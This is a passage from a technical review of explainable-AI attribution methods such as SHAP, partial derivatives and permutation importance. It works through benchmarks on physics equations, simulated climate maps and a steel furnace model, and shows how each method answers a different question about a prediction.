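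The result also holds for other numbers. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for a two-class version and found that slopes, permutation importance and both kinds of SHAP value all credit the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had found the same for permutation importance and SHAP in a simulation. Some methods did give the suppressor zero, including the covariance between each input and the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ here. But this covariance would also be zero for both inputs of the product $x_1x_2$ from the earlier section, even though they determine the output completely.

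On the other reading, the scores are correct. The model does depend on $x_2$, since raising it by 1 with $x_1$ fixed lowers the prediction by 1. Someone who stops measuring $x_2$ loses half of the explained variance. The identity $y = x_1 - x_2$ also holds exactly in the data, so a formula for $y$ in terms of the inputs has to include $x_2$. But the example has no generating function in the sense used so far, because $x_1$ was computed from $y$ rather than $y$ from the inputs. Haufe and colleagues also find it hard to say in what sense the model "uses" $x_2$, because the prediction $x_1 - x_2$ equals $z$, which is independent of $x_2$.

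*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example that illustrates both interpretations. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 per gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The chance of diabetes is 15%, whatever the breakfast. If the reading is 139, the probability of diabetes is about 91% after 60 grams of carbohydrate but about 0.3% after 110 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Conditional SHAP values therefore show a large breakfast lowering the risk. This is correct as an account of the diagnosis, and a doctor who ignored breakfast would misjudge many patients, but it would be absurd as medical advice because eating more carbohydrate does not change whether the patient has diabetes.

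Martin and Haufe avoid scoring each input on its own because that misses interactions. Their example, the product of two 0/1 inputs, does have main effects, but the point holds for inputs of −1 and 1. To calculate what $x_2$ adds to a known $x_1$, they treat $x_1$ as if someone had set it by hand, which cuts its link to $y$ and $d$. Knowing $x_2$ then reveals nothing about $y$, so $x_2$ gets an attribution of 0. The attribution of $x_1$ stays at $0.75z + 0.25d$, as in the conditional version, so the two no longer add up to the prediction $z$. The method also needs a causal diagram, which correlated data alone cannot supply.

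## One hundred physics equations

The examples so far were individual functions, and a researcher can choose an individual function that favours a particular method. Imai Aldeia and de França reduced that risk by using 100 equations from mechanics, electromagnetism and quantum physics. Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark had collected the equations from Richard Feynman's lectures in 2020 to test symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data.

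For each equation, Imai Aldeia and de França used 1,000 training rows. They generated 30 test rows by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over each input's range, and added no noise. They tuned and trained ten types of model: linear regression, lasso, a single decision tree, random forests, boosted trees, support vector machines, neural networks, k-nearest neighbours (which averages the outputs of the most similar training rows) and two symbolic regression programs, Operon and ITEA. They repeated the training 30 times for models whose training involved chance.

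They applied partial derivatives (under the name "partial effects"), SHAP, permutation importance, integrated gradients and four other methods to these models. Of these four, SAGE applies Shapley's rule to the model's predictive power instead of to single predictions, and Morris sensitivity averages the effects of finite steps. LIME and ELA fit a linear model around one case, LIME using random points near it and ELA using its nearest neighbours in the data. A ninth method assigned random ranks to show how a worthless explanation would score.

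Two definitions differ from those used so far. Permutation importance is now the drop in $R^2$, the share of the output's variance that the model explains. The global score for partial effects is now the average absolute slope in one input with the other inputs fixed at a representative value, which can hide interactions. In the Ishigami function, for example, the slope in $x_3$ is $0.4x_3^3\sin x_1$. If $x_1$ is fixed at its mean of 0, this slope is zero everywhere, so $x_3$ would score zero even though its total effect is 24%.

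### Each method against itself

Imai Aldeia and de França argue that SHAP values can't be compared directly with slopes because the two measure different things. They therefore give each method its own reference by applying it to the true equation, and compare the method's results on a trained model with that reference. For example, they compare the SHAP values of a random forest with the SHAP values of the equation.

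A good score then means that the trained model resembles the equation in whatever respect the method detects, but it is not evidence that the method measures something useful. For example, a method that ignored the model and always returned the column numbers 1, 2, 3 would match its own reference perfectly. If all methods were scored against the same reference, a good score would mean that a method computes that reference quantity, and a method designed to compute something else would score badly even if it worked as intended.

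Two measures compare an explanation $\psi$ of the trained model with its reference $e$:

$$\cos(e,\psi) = \frac{e\cdot\psi}{\|e\|\,\|\psi\|}, \qquad \mathrm{NMSE}(e,\psi) = \frac{\sum_j (e_j-\psi_j)^2}{\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2}.$$

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of scores are proportional, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) also counts errors in the size of the scores, and its best value is 0.

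Three further measures concern robustness, meaning how an explanation behaves when the case changes slightly. They need an explanation for a single case, so they don't apply to permutation importance. With $x'$ a random neighbour of $x$ and $p$ a random small step, they are

$$\text{stability} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\psi(x)-\psi(x')\|^2, \qquad \text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p\cdot\psi(x) - (f(x)-f(x-p))\big)^2\Big],$$

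where lower is better, and the Jaccard stability, which is the overlap between the sets of most important inputs at $x$ and at $x'$. Imai Aldeia and de França used only the single most important input, so each comparison gives 1 or 0. The neighbours lie about 3% of a standard deviation away.

For steps this small, infidelity effectively tests whether an attribution matches the slope. For $f = 3x$, the slope predicts the change in output exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The correct SHAP value is $3(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of $x$, and its infidelity is the average of $9p^2(x-\mu-1)^2$, which is zero only where $x = \mu+1$.

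### Scores by method and model

The two symbolic regression programs predicted best, and the linear models and the single tree predicted worst. Between them, the two programs recovered the exact equation for about 42% of the data sets. In those cases every explanation agrees with its reference automatically, because the model and the equation are the same function. ITEA had an advantage because almost half of the equations fit the restricted kind of formula it searches for.

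The median cosine similarities for global scores were as follows:

| Method | Linear regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Neural network | Operon | ITEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial effects | 0.99 | – | – | – | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Permutation importance | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SAGE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
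| Morris sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random ranks | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

These figures hardly separate the methods. Random ranks already get about 0.85 because all the scores are positive. For example, if one shuffles the ranks 1, 2, 3 twice independently, the average cosine between the two lists is $12/14 \approx 0.86$. The cosines for a worthless explanation and a perfect one therefore differ by only about 0.15.

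Imai Aldeia and de França read the high cosine values as a sign that most combinations get the direction of each input's effect right. The global scores of SHAP and partial effects are averages of absolute values, so they don't indicate direction. Even for single cases, a high cosine is weak evidence of correct directions, since the explanations $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ give the second input opposite signs but have a cosine of 0.98.

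The NMSE was more informative. The symbolic regression models had the smallest errors with every global method. Inaccurate models affected Morris sensitivity most, while the other methods had small errors except with the linear models. For single cases, SHAP had the smaller errors on neural networks and other opaque models.

The conclusion that partial effects and SHAP are the most robust methods comes from the single-case results. Partial effects, SHAP and ELA had the best Jaccard stability with every model. But ELA was worse than random ranks on infidelity, and integrated gradients were worse than random ranks on stability for tree ensembles and k-nearest neighbours. Partial effects and SHAP were the only methods without a serious failure.

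This result is weaker for partial effects than it seems, because the comparison includes them for only four of the ten model types (linear regression, lasso, Operon and ITEA). Trees have no useful slopes, but neural networks do, and they are the models most likely to combine good predictions with wrong slopes. The benchmark therefore does not test slopes for neural networks, where people use them most.

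On global cosine similarity, permutation importance matched SHAP for eight of the ten model types and scored 0.01 lower for linear regression and lasso. It was also much faster, taking about 7 seconds for a random forest, compared with 111 for SHAP. The only reason it wasn't labelled "robust" is that the robustness measures can't be applied to it.

### Potential energy by hand

One of the equations gives the potential energy of a mass $m$ at height $z$ under the gravitational acceleration $g$:

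$$U = mgz.$$

In the original database, all three inputs are uniform between 1 and 5 (Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues, 2022, *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery*). Each input has mean 3 and variance 4/3, and the average output is 27.

The slopes are $gz$, $mz$ and $mg$, and each has a root-mean-square of $31/3 \approx 10.3$. Working through the orders in which the inputs can arrive gives the SHAP value of the mass,

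$$\phi_m = (m-3)\Big(3 + \frac{g+z}{2} + \frac{gz}{3}\Big),$$

and the other two follow by swapping letters. The first factor has an average size of 1 and the second averages 9, so the mean absolute SHAP value is 9 for each input. Each total effect is 142, or 38% of the output variance of 374. The permutation importance is 285 in squared error, or 0.76 as a drop in $R^2$. All three methods report a three-way tie. (The tie also breaks the NMSE, which divides by the variance of the reference scores. That variance is zero here, or pure sampling noise if one estimates the scores from data.)

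At a single case, the inputs have different slopes and SHAP values. Let $m=5$, $g=3$ and $z=1$, so that $U = mgz = 15$. The slopes with respect to $m$, $g$ and $z$ are 3, 5 and 15. Their SHAP values are 12, 0 and −24, which add up to the difference between $U$ and its average, $15 - 27 = -12$.

This equation also shows why an inaccurate model can get nearly perfect scores. The best linear model of $U$, $27 + 9(m-3) + 9(g-3) + 9(z-3)$, explains 87% of the variance but contains no interaction. Its mean absolute SHAP value is 9 for each input, the same as for the equation, and its global partial effects also match if the other inputs are fixed at their means. Only permutation importance differs, with a drop in $R^2$ of 0.58 for the linear model and 0.76 for the equation. This difference doesn't affect the cosine similarity because the three inputs still have equal scores.

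At the case above, the linear model's slopes are 9, 9 and 9, while the true slopes are 3, 5 and 15, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.83 and an NMSE of 1.06. The same model's SHAP values are 18, 0 and −18, while the true values are 12, 0 and −24, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.95 and an NMSE of 0.11. SHAP scores better here because it averages over other cases, which removes some of the model's error. Ranking methods by these measures therefore partly ranks them by how little a model's errors affect them.

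### The ranges decide the ranking

The tie came from the ranges, because the formula treats its three inputs alike. For a product of independent positive inputs, each score has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{RMS}_j = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}{\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]}}, \qquad \text{mean absolute SHAP}_j = \mathbb{E}[f]\,\frac{\mathbb{E}|x_j-\mu_j|}{\mu_j}, \qquad \mathrm{PI}_j = 2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_j)}{\mathbb{E}[x_j^2]}.$$

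SHAP and permutation importance rank highest the input that varies most relative to its own size, while the partial derivative ranks highest the input with the smallest values, regardless of how much they vary.

The next table compares three sets of ranges. The realistic ranges come from Matsubara and colleagues, who fixed $g$ at 9.807 and varied $m$ and $z$ from 0.01 to 1 on a logarithmic scale. The last set describes someone lifting weights of 1 to 5 kg onto shelves 2 to 3 metres high at different places on Earth, where $g$ lies between about 9.78 and 9.83.

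| Ranges | Input | Root-mean-square slope | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original database | $m$, $g$, $z$ (each) | 10.3 | 9 | 285 |
| Realistic | $m$, $z$ (each) | 3.23 | 0.42 | 1.30 |
| | $g$ | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Shelves | $m$ | 24.7 | 24.5 | 1,624 |
| | $z$ | 31.5 | 7.4 | 166 |
| | $g$ | 8.1 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

On the shelves, SHAP and permutation importance rank the mass first, while the slopes rank the height first. Swapping the ranges of $m$ and $z$ would reverse both orders. The slope in $g$ stays well above zero even in the realistic data, where $g$ never changes, because the energy would change if $g$ did. Multiplying each slope by the input's standard deviation makes the rankings agree. On the shelves, the scaled slopes are 28.5 for $m$, 9.1 for $z$ and 0.12 for $g$, which are the square roots of the total effects.

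When inputs have different roles in a formula, the formula affects how important each one is, but their ranges can matter more. The elastic energy of a spring is $\tfrac12kx^2$, with stiffness $k$ and displacement $x$. If both range from 1 to 5, the displacement has a total effect of 78% and the stiffness 32%, because the displacement is squared. If the displacement ranges only from 3 to 3.5, its total effect falls to 6% and that of the stiffness rises to 95%.

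The database's input ranges therefore matter, but they were chosen for convenience. Matsubara and colleagues point out that the database treats physical constants as variables, so the speed of light, for example, ranges from 1 to 5. Many equations that describe different physics become the same problem. The friction law $F = \mu N$ and the electric force $F = qE$ are both products of two inputs between 1 and 5. About a quarter of the equations have at least one such duplicate, so the 100 equations provide fewer than 100 separate tests. *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022), a review, adds that the ranges of some equations had to avoid division by zero and square roots of negative numbers.

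The database also has no irrelevant inputs and no inputs that depend on each other, both of which caused trouble in earlier sections. Matsubara and colleagues built 120 data sets with realistic ranges and another 120 with added irrelevant inputs. They used them to test whether programs recover the equation, but the three explanation methods could be run on them too.

### Does a more accurate model give a better explanation?

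Imai Aldeia and de França concluded that explanation quality correlates with model quality. They based this partly on the poor NMSE of the linear models and partly on a second experiment with four harder functions from the symbolic regression literature. The figures below are medians, and the last three columns are cosine similarities for single cases.

| Function | Model | Mean absolute prediction error | Partial effects | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
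|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korns-11 | ITEA | 7.67 | −0.07 | −0.48 | 1.00 |
| | Operon | 7.26 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Korns-12 | ITEA | 0.92 | 0.00 | −0.34 | 1.00 |
| | Operon | 0.88 | 0.00 | −0.07 | 1.00 |
| Vladislavleva-4 | ITEA | 1.41 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| | Operon | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Pagie-1 | ITEA | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Operon | 0.01 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Korns-11 and Korns-12 support the conclusion. Korns-11 is $6.87 + 11\cos(7.23x^3)$, with four irrelevant inputs besides $x$. ITEA returned a sum of nine cosines that used all five inputs, and at some points its slope was zero in $x$ but large in one or two irrelevant inputs. But the programs had almost no chance of finding the right function, because the cosine completes about 145,000 waves for $x$ between −50 and 10, and the data had only 1,000 rows.

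The other two functions fit the conclusion less well. On Pagie-1, ITEA's error was zero to two decimals, yet its SHAP values pointed away from those of the true function. If a model is close to the truth everywhere, its SHAP values must be close as well, so either ITEA's formula was far off in places that the error figure missed or the SHAP estimates were faulty. On Vladislavleva-4, Operon's mean absolute error was about a seventh of ITEA's, but its slopes agreed much less with the reference. (Operon's squared error was the larger of the two, which suggests a few very bad predictions.)

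Later work separates accuracy from explanation quality more clearly. In their Lorenz-63 test, Higgs and colleagues also gave each family of methods its own reference. The reference for slopes was the derivative of the true forecast, and the reference for methods with a chosen baseline, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, was that derivative accumulated along the path from the baseline to the case. The sizes of the explanations correlated with the sizes of their references at 0.86 to 0.99 when the reference matched the method, apart from one variant of a method that discards negative contributions. The correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33 when the reference belonged to the other family. Signs agreed 90% to 100% of the time with matched references and 65% to 76% with mismatched ones. These results support the decision of Imai Aldeia and de França not to judge slopes and SHAP values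 against the same reference. They also support the suspicion that getting signs right is weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

The two studies' findings on accuracy seem to conflict because Imai Aldeia and de França compared models with one another, while Higgs and colleagues compared regions within one model. In the stable regions of the Lorenz system, small errors hardly grow, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. In the unstable corridor between them, forecasts were slightly worse, but six of the seven methods gave better explanations. A more accurate model may well have better explanations on average, even if its explanations are worst where its predictions are most accurate.

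*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found disagreement between models too. Across 24 data sets and 93,510 pairwise comparisons, models of different types gave different attributions even when their predictions were equivalent. The paper also proves that interactions in the generating process keep this gap above zero however much data one collects. The linear model of $U = mgz$ shows why in a simple case, although it is less accurate than the equation. With unlimited data, its SHAP values at the case above would still be 18, 0 and −18.

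*XAI-Units* (2025) instead uses models built by hand so that the correct attributions, relative to a baseline input, follow from their construction. This can reveal when a method is wrong about a model, which scoring each method against itself can't do. However, exact slopes would usually count as errors, because a slope involves no baseline.

Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on synthetic data with known explanations and varied the correlation between inputs. Correlation affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. MAPLE, which fits linear models locally, beat the SHAP-type methods when the correlation was high. The physics equations have only independent inputs, so SHAP's near-perfect scores on them may not carry over to data with correlated inputs.

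## A climate index and a steel furnace: known contributions and known slopes

Imai Aldeia and de França scored each method against the results the same method gave on the true equation. Two studies of simulated scientific problems instead each compared several methods with a single ground truth, which was each input's contribution to a prediction in a climate problem and the slope in a model of a steel furnace.

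### The climate benchmark

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural network attribution methods for problems in geoscience*, imitated the task of predicting a region's climate from a map of sea surface temperatures. The map has 458 points, and the value at each point is the departure from the normal temperature for the season. They drew a million maps from a multivariate normal distribution with the correlations of real monthly observations, so neighbouring points tend to be warm or cold together. The output is

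$$y = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ consists of straight pieces that meet at five break points, one of which is always zero. The slopes of the pieces are random, but similar at neighbouring points. The function has no interactions, so the contribution of point $i$ to a prediction is $C_i(x_i)$. Adding 1 to one function and subtracting 1 from another would leave $y$ unchanged, but the condition $C_i(0) = 0$ rules this out. It also means that every contribution is measured relative to a map of zeros.

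Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 maps. On the other 100,000, it explained slightly more than 99% of the variance, while a linear regression explained 65%. They applied eight explanation methods to the network and, for each test map, computed the correlation between each method's explanation and the true contributions over the 458 points.

| Method | Score for a map point | Average correlation with the truth |
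|---|---|---|
| Slope | Partial derivative of the network's output | about 0 |
| Smoothed slope | Average slope over copies of the map with added noise | about 0 |
| Slope times input | Slope multiplied by the point's value | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope on the line from a map of zeros, multiplied by the point's value | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion | Change in the prediction when the point is set to zero | about 0.8 |
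| Layer-wise relevance propagation, basic rule | Share of the prediction, passed back layer by layer in proportion to what each unit fed forward | about 0.8 |

The remaining two methods pass back only positive signals, and they gave every point the sign of the prediction. In one example the network's prediction was positive, and both methods marked the whole Atlantic as raising it, although the Atlantic had lowered the true output.

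### Why correct slopes score zero

The slopes' score of zero has little to do with the network, because even the exact slopes of the generating function have an average correlation of zero with the contributions. If every $C_i$ is a straight line, $\beta_i x_i$, its slope $\beta_i$ has the same sign as the contribution at warm points and the opposite sign at cold ones. Reversing the sign of every temperature on the map leaves the slopes unchanged but reverses the sign of every contribution, and so of the correlation. A map and its reverse are equally likely, so the correlation averages to zero. For curved functions, the same argument holds on average over the random choice of functions.

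The benchmark therefore can't show whether the network's slopes are right. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that slopes may be suitable for measuring sensitivity, and object only to reading them as contributions. Higgs and colleagues got a similar result from their Lorenz-63 network, without using random functions. The correlation between slopes and methods of the slope-times-input type was between −0.08 and 0.02.

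### Slope times input

A slope is in units of output per unit of input, so multiplying it by the input gives a value in units of output, like a contribution. For a linear function without a constant term, this product is exactly the input's contribution relative to zero.

For other functions, slope times input only approximates the contribution. If the contribution is $x^k$, slope times input is $kx^k$, which is twice the contribution for a parabola and a third of it for a cube root. For $x_1x_2$, each input gets a score of $x_1x_2$, so the scores add up to twice the output. In the climate functions, the error begins at the first breakpoint away from zero. If the slope is 1 up to $x = 1$ and 3 beyond it, the contribution at $x = 2$ is $1 + 3 = 4$, but slope times input gives 6.

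This limits how well the method can do on the benchmark. In a simplified version with independent slopes on each piece and four randomly placed breaks besides the one at zero, the product of the generating function's own slope and the input has a correlation of about 0.7 with the true contributions. A score of 0.8 is therefore about as good as one could expect, even from a perfect network.

Integrated gradients and occlusion both return $C_i(x_i)$ exactly on the generating function, so their shortfall must come from the network, which can shift part of a contribution between strongly correlated neighbours with little change in its predictions. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) repeated the benchmark with increasingly correlated maps in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* and found that networks of nearly equal accuracy could get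 very different explanations. Scoring patches of neighbouring points instead of single points reduced the differences substantially.

Slope times input also depends on where zero lies. If an output rises by 0.5 per degree, a temperature of 20 °C scores 10. The same temperature in kelvin is 293 and scores about 147, although the slope is still 0.5. The climate benchmark avoids this problem because its inputs are departures from normal, where zero means no departure.

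### SHAP in the follow-up studies

The climate benchmark did not include SHAP, but we can calculate SHAP values for the generating function. If absent inputs are set to zero, adding input $i$ always changes the output by $C_i(x_i)$, so its SHAP value equals the true contribution. If absent inputs are filled in from background rows, the SHAP value is $C_i(x_i)$ minus its average. For a function that is flat below zero and has a slope of 2 above it, the average contribution is 0.80. A point at its normal temperature would then have a SHAP value of −0.80 and a "true" contribution of 0, both correct for their respective baselines.

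Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, tested Deep SHAP against a known truth, though on a classification task. They trained a network to decide whether square or circular frames covered more area in generated images of 65 × 65 pixels. Relative to a blank image, each pixel of a square frame counts toward "square" and each pixel of a circular frame counts against it. The network was right more than 99% of the time. In their example images, the correlation between Deep SHAP's attributions and the known truth was 0.5 to 0.6, about the same as for slope times input and integrated gradients. A version of relevance propagation that combines two rules reached 0.8 to 0.9.

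They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. Frame pixels now had the value 0 and background pixels had the value −1. Deep SHAP gave results similar to those before the shift. Slope times input assigned zero to the body of every frame because the input there was zero.

The same paper illustrates the difference between slopes and contributions with $\sin x_1 + \cos x_2$ at the point $(0, 0)$. The slopes are 1 and 0 and the stated contributions are 0 and 1, so they rank the variables in opposite orders. But the contribution of 1 for $x_2$ requires a baseline at which $\cos x_2$ is zero or averages zero. If the baseline is $(0, 0)$ itself, both contributions are 0.

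In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) studied that issue with climate-model data. Their network estimated a year's global mean temperature from a map of that year's temperatures, and gave 15.4 °C for 2022. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions have to add up to about 15.4 °C, and they lay mostly between 55°S and 55°N. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they add up to only 1.3 °C, and the Himalayas, which had hardly mattered before, became one of the most important regions. Deep SHAP and integrated gradients gave almost identical maps for each of four baselines. The true contributions are unknown. Mamalakis and colleagues think the two methods agreed because the network was simple and the task nearly linear.

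The climate benchmark has no interactions either, so SHAP with a baseline of zeros would probably have scored about 0.8 there, like integrated gradients.

### The furnace benchmark

Electric arc furnaces melt steel, and their chemistry is complicated enough to make a demanding test. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, converted an existing furnace simulation into a differentiable program. For each simulated batch of steel, it returns the proportion of carbon and the slope of that proportion with respect to the operating settings, including the arc's power and the rates at which the operator adds oxygen, carbon and ferromanganese. A week of simulation produced about 10,000 batches.

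They also made a simpler data set of 5,000 rows from a polynomial with random coefficients between 0 and 1,

$$f = k_1x_1^2 + k_2x_2^2 + k_3x_1x_2 + k_4x_1 + k_5x_2 + k_6,$$

where both inputs are uniform between −5 and 5.

Kantz and colleagues trained a linear regression, a group of four small neural networks and LightGBM, a program that builds collections of decision trees. They applied five explanation methods:

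- the model's slope, estimated with finite differences for the trees;
- the average slope over the ten most similar rows;
- accumulated local effects, which add up slopes over the same kind of neighbourhood and weight them by how plausible each combination of inputs is;
- LIME;
- SHAP, in a version suited to each model.

### Putting scores on a common scale

These methods return numbers in different units and of very different sizes. To compare them, Kantz and colleagues multiplied each score $w_j$ by the value of its input, and then rescaled the results for each row so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1:

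$$\tilde w_j = w_j x_j, \qquad \bar w_j = \frac{\tilde w_j - \min_k \tilde w_k}{\max_k \tilde w_k - \min_k \tilde w_k}.$$

They treated the true slopes $w^*_j$ the same way. The final score is 1 minus the average squared difference between $\bar w_j$ and $\bar w^*_j$, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

The first step changes the ground truth from the slope to the slope times the input. The second step discards the overall size of the scores and the position of zero. If three inputs have products of −10, 0 and 1, the rescaled values are 0, 0.91 and 1, so the input with the strongest effect gets 0 and the one with no effect gets nearly the top score.

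With only two inputs, as in the polynomial, one input always gets 1 and the other 0. The squared difference for a row is then 0 if the explanation orders the inputs correctly and 1 if it does not, so the score is the share of rows ordered correctly. Random ordering would give 0.5. Kantz and colleagues measured this chance score at about 0.55 by feeding random data to the trained models. When they trained the models on random data instead, the neural networks still reached about 0.75 with the slope-based methods, although with large variation. A score of 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the process.

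SHAP and LIME scored poorly on the polynomial even without noise. For SHAP, the scoring rule is a likely cause. A SHAP value is already in units of output, so multiplying it by the input counts the input twice. If the polynomial had only its linear terms, the correct SHAP values would be $k_4x_1$ and $k_5x_2$, which equal slope times input and should score perfectly. The rule turns them into $k_4x_1^2$ and $k_5x_2^2$. Reversing the signs of both inputs reverses the true order but leaves the rule's order unchanged, so the two orders agree in exactly half of the rows. Perfect SHAP values of the true function would therefore score 0.5, the same as random ordering.

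The result is the same if the polynomial has only second-degree terms. When both inputs change sign, the true products stay the same, but the SHAP values multiplied by the inputs change sign. The actual polynomial has both kinds of terms, so its score need not be exactly 0.5, but the second-degree terms usually dominate between −5 and 5. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours slope-based methods and partly explains the low scores, but it may explain nearly all of SHAP's failure on the polynomial.

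On the furnace, removing the extra multiplication would probably not be enough, because settings such as the arc's power are positive and may lie far from zero. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, where both inputs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Slope times input is about 30 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ nearly always has the larger value. The SHAP values are $3(x_1 - 10)$ and $x_2 - 10$, and $x_1$ has the larger value in only half of the rows. The results differ because slope times input uses a baseline of zero for every setting, while SHAP uses average operation.

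### How noise changed the scores

To test robustness, Kantz and colleagues added random noise to the training inputs, in proportion to each input's range. They left the evaluation data clean and repeated everything 50 times with different splits, keeping each furnace run entirely in either the training or the evaluation data.

Noise made the predictions worse, and the scores of the slope-based methods generally fell too. On the furnace data, averaged slopes and accumulated local effects came closest to the truth when applied to the trees. Plain slopes were less reliable, and Kantz and colleagues conclude that the slope at a single point is often not enough. This is especially plausible for trees, whose slopes at single points depend heavily on the step size.

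A little noise improved the trees' scores with all three slope-based methods. Kantz and colleagues suggest that it smooths the slopes. Beyond that, the scores stayed fairly constant as long as the trees predicted well.

The common scale may make the explanations look more robust than they are, because rescaling removes any error that is proportionally the same for all inputs. Noise in the inputs flattens a fitted model. For example, if a linear function has two independent uniform inputs and the noise has a standard deviation of half their range, a linear regression learns slopes that are a quarter of the true ones. Its $R^2$ on clean data drops to 0.44, but the rescaled slopes would still score 1.

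### The two tests side by side

| | Climate benchmark | Furnace benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Contribution relative to zero | Slope, multiplied by the input and rescaled |
| Score of a worthless explanation | 0 | about 0.55 |
| Plain slopes | about 0 | depends on the model's accuracy |
| Slopes averaged over nearby cases | about 0 | among the best |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | not tested |
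| SHAP | not tested, probably about 0.8 with a baseline of zeros | low, even without noise |
| Permutation importance | not tested | not tested |

Averaged slopes fail on the climate maps and do well on the furnace, and SHAP would probably do the reverse. Neither failure would show that the method is computed incorrectly, because the climate benchmark scores methods against known contributions, which averaged slopes don't measure, and the furnace benchmark scores them against known slopes, which SHAP doesn't measure.

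The two studies agree more about slopes than their scores suggest, because the furnace study multiplies every slope by its input before scoring it. Doing the same on the climate maps raises the score for slopes from 0 to 0.8.

Both studies leave out permutation importance. It gives one score per input for a whole data set, while both ground truths apply to single predictions. The climate benchmark could still provide an exact reference for it, because the generating function is a sum of one-input terms. The permutation importance of point $i$ is therefore twice the variance of $C_i(x_i)$, even though the points are correlated. The trained network might give different values, because shuffling forces it to extrapolate.

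The furnace has no such formula, so one would have to shuffle each setting and rerun the simulation. For six settings and 10,000 batches, this would take about six weeks at the original speed.

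## How to judge faithfulness when the truth is known

The climate and furnace benchmarks each scored every method against one kind of truth, and the scores depended largely on which kind was used. A function of one input shows why. Let $f = x^2$, with $x$ standard normal, and take the case $x = 1$.

The SHAP value is 0 because the prediction and the average prediction are both 1. This correctly measures how far the prediction is from the average. The slope is 2, which correctly describes the effect of a small rise in $x$. For a rise of 0.1, the predicted change is 0.20 and the true change is 0.21. Permutation importance is 4, twice the variance of $x^2$, and correctly measures how much accuracy the model loses without usable values of $x$.

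Each number is wrong as an answer to the other questions. Someone who reads the SHAP value of 0 as the effect of raising $x$ will expect the prediction to stay the same. If they read the slope of 2 as the contribution of $x$, they will expect the prediction to differ from the average by 2, but the two are equal. The permutation importance of 4 is the same for every case, so it cannot describe the case at $x = 1$.

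### Matching the method to the question

Small changes in a question's wording can change its answer, as the following list for $f = x^2$ at $x = 1$ shows.

| Question | Exact answer | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| How far does $x$ move this prediction from the average? | 0 | SHAP value |
| How fast does the output change as $x$ starts to rise? | 2 | Slope |
| How much does the output change if $x$ goes from 1 to 2? | 3 | Run the function twice |
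| How much does the squared error rise if we shuffle $x$? | 4 | Permutation importance |
| How much does it rise if we drop $x$ and retrain? | 2 | Retrain, or halve the permutation importance if the inputs are independent |

None of the three methods answers the middle question, though people probably ask it most often. The slope would give 2 and the difference in SHAP values would give 3, but only because this function has no other inputs.

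"Relative to what?" is also part of the question. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, studied the function

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$ is standard normal, $X_2$ is normal with mean 2 and variance 1, $X_3$ is uniform between −1 and 2, and $X_4$ is 1 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. For the case $(0.5, 2, 1, 1)$ the exact answers are:

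| Quantity | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution relative to inputs of zero | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contribution relative to the average inputs | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| SHAP value (relative to the average output) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

$X_2$ has the largest contribution in the second row. It has none in the last two because its value is exactly average. The contribution of $X_3$ drops from 0.75 to 0 between the last two rows because the average of $X_3^2$ is 1, while the square of the average of $X_3$ is 0.25.

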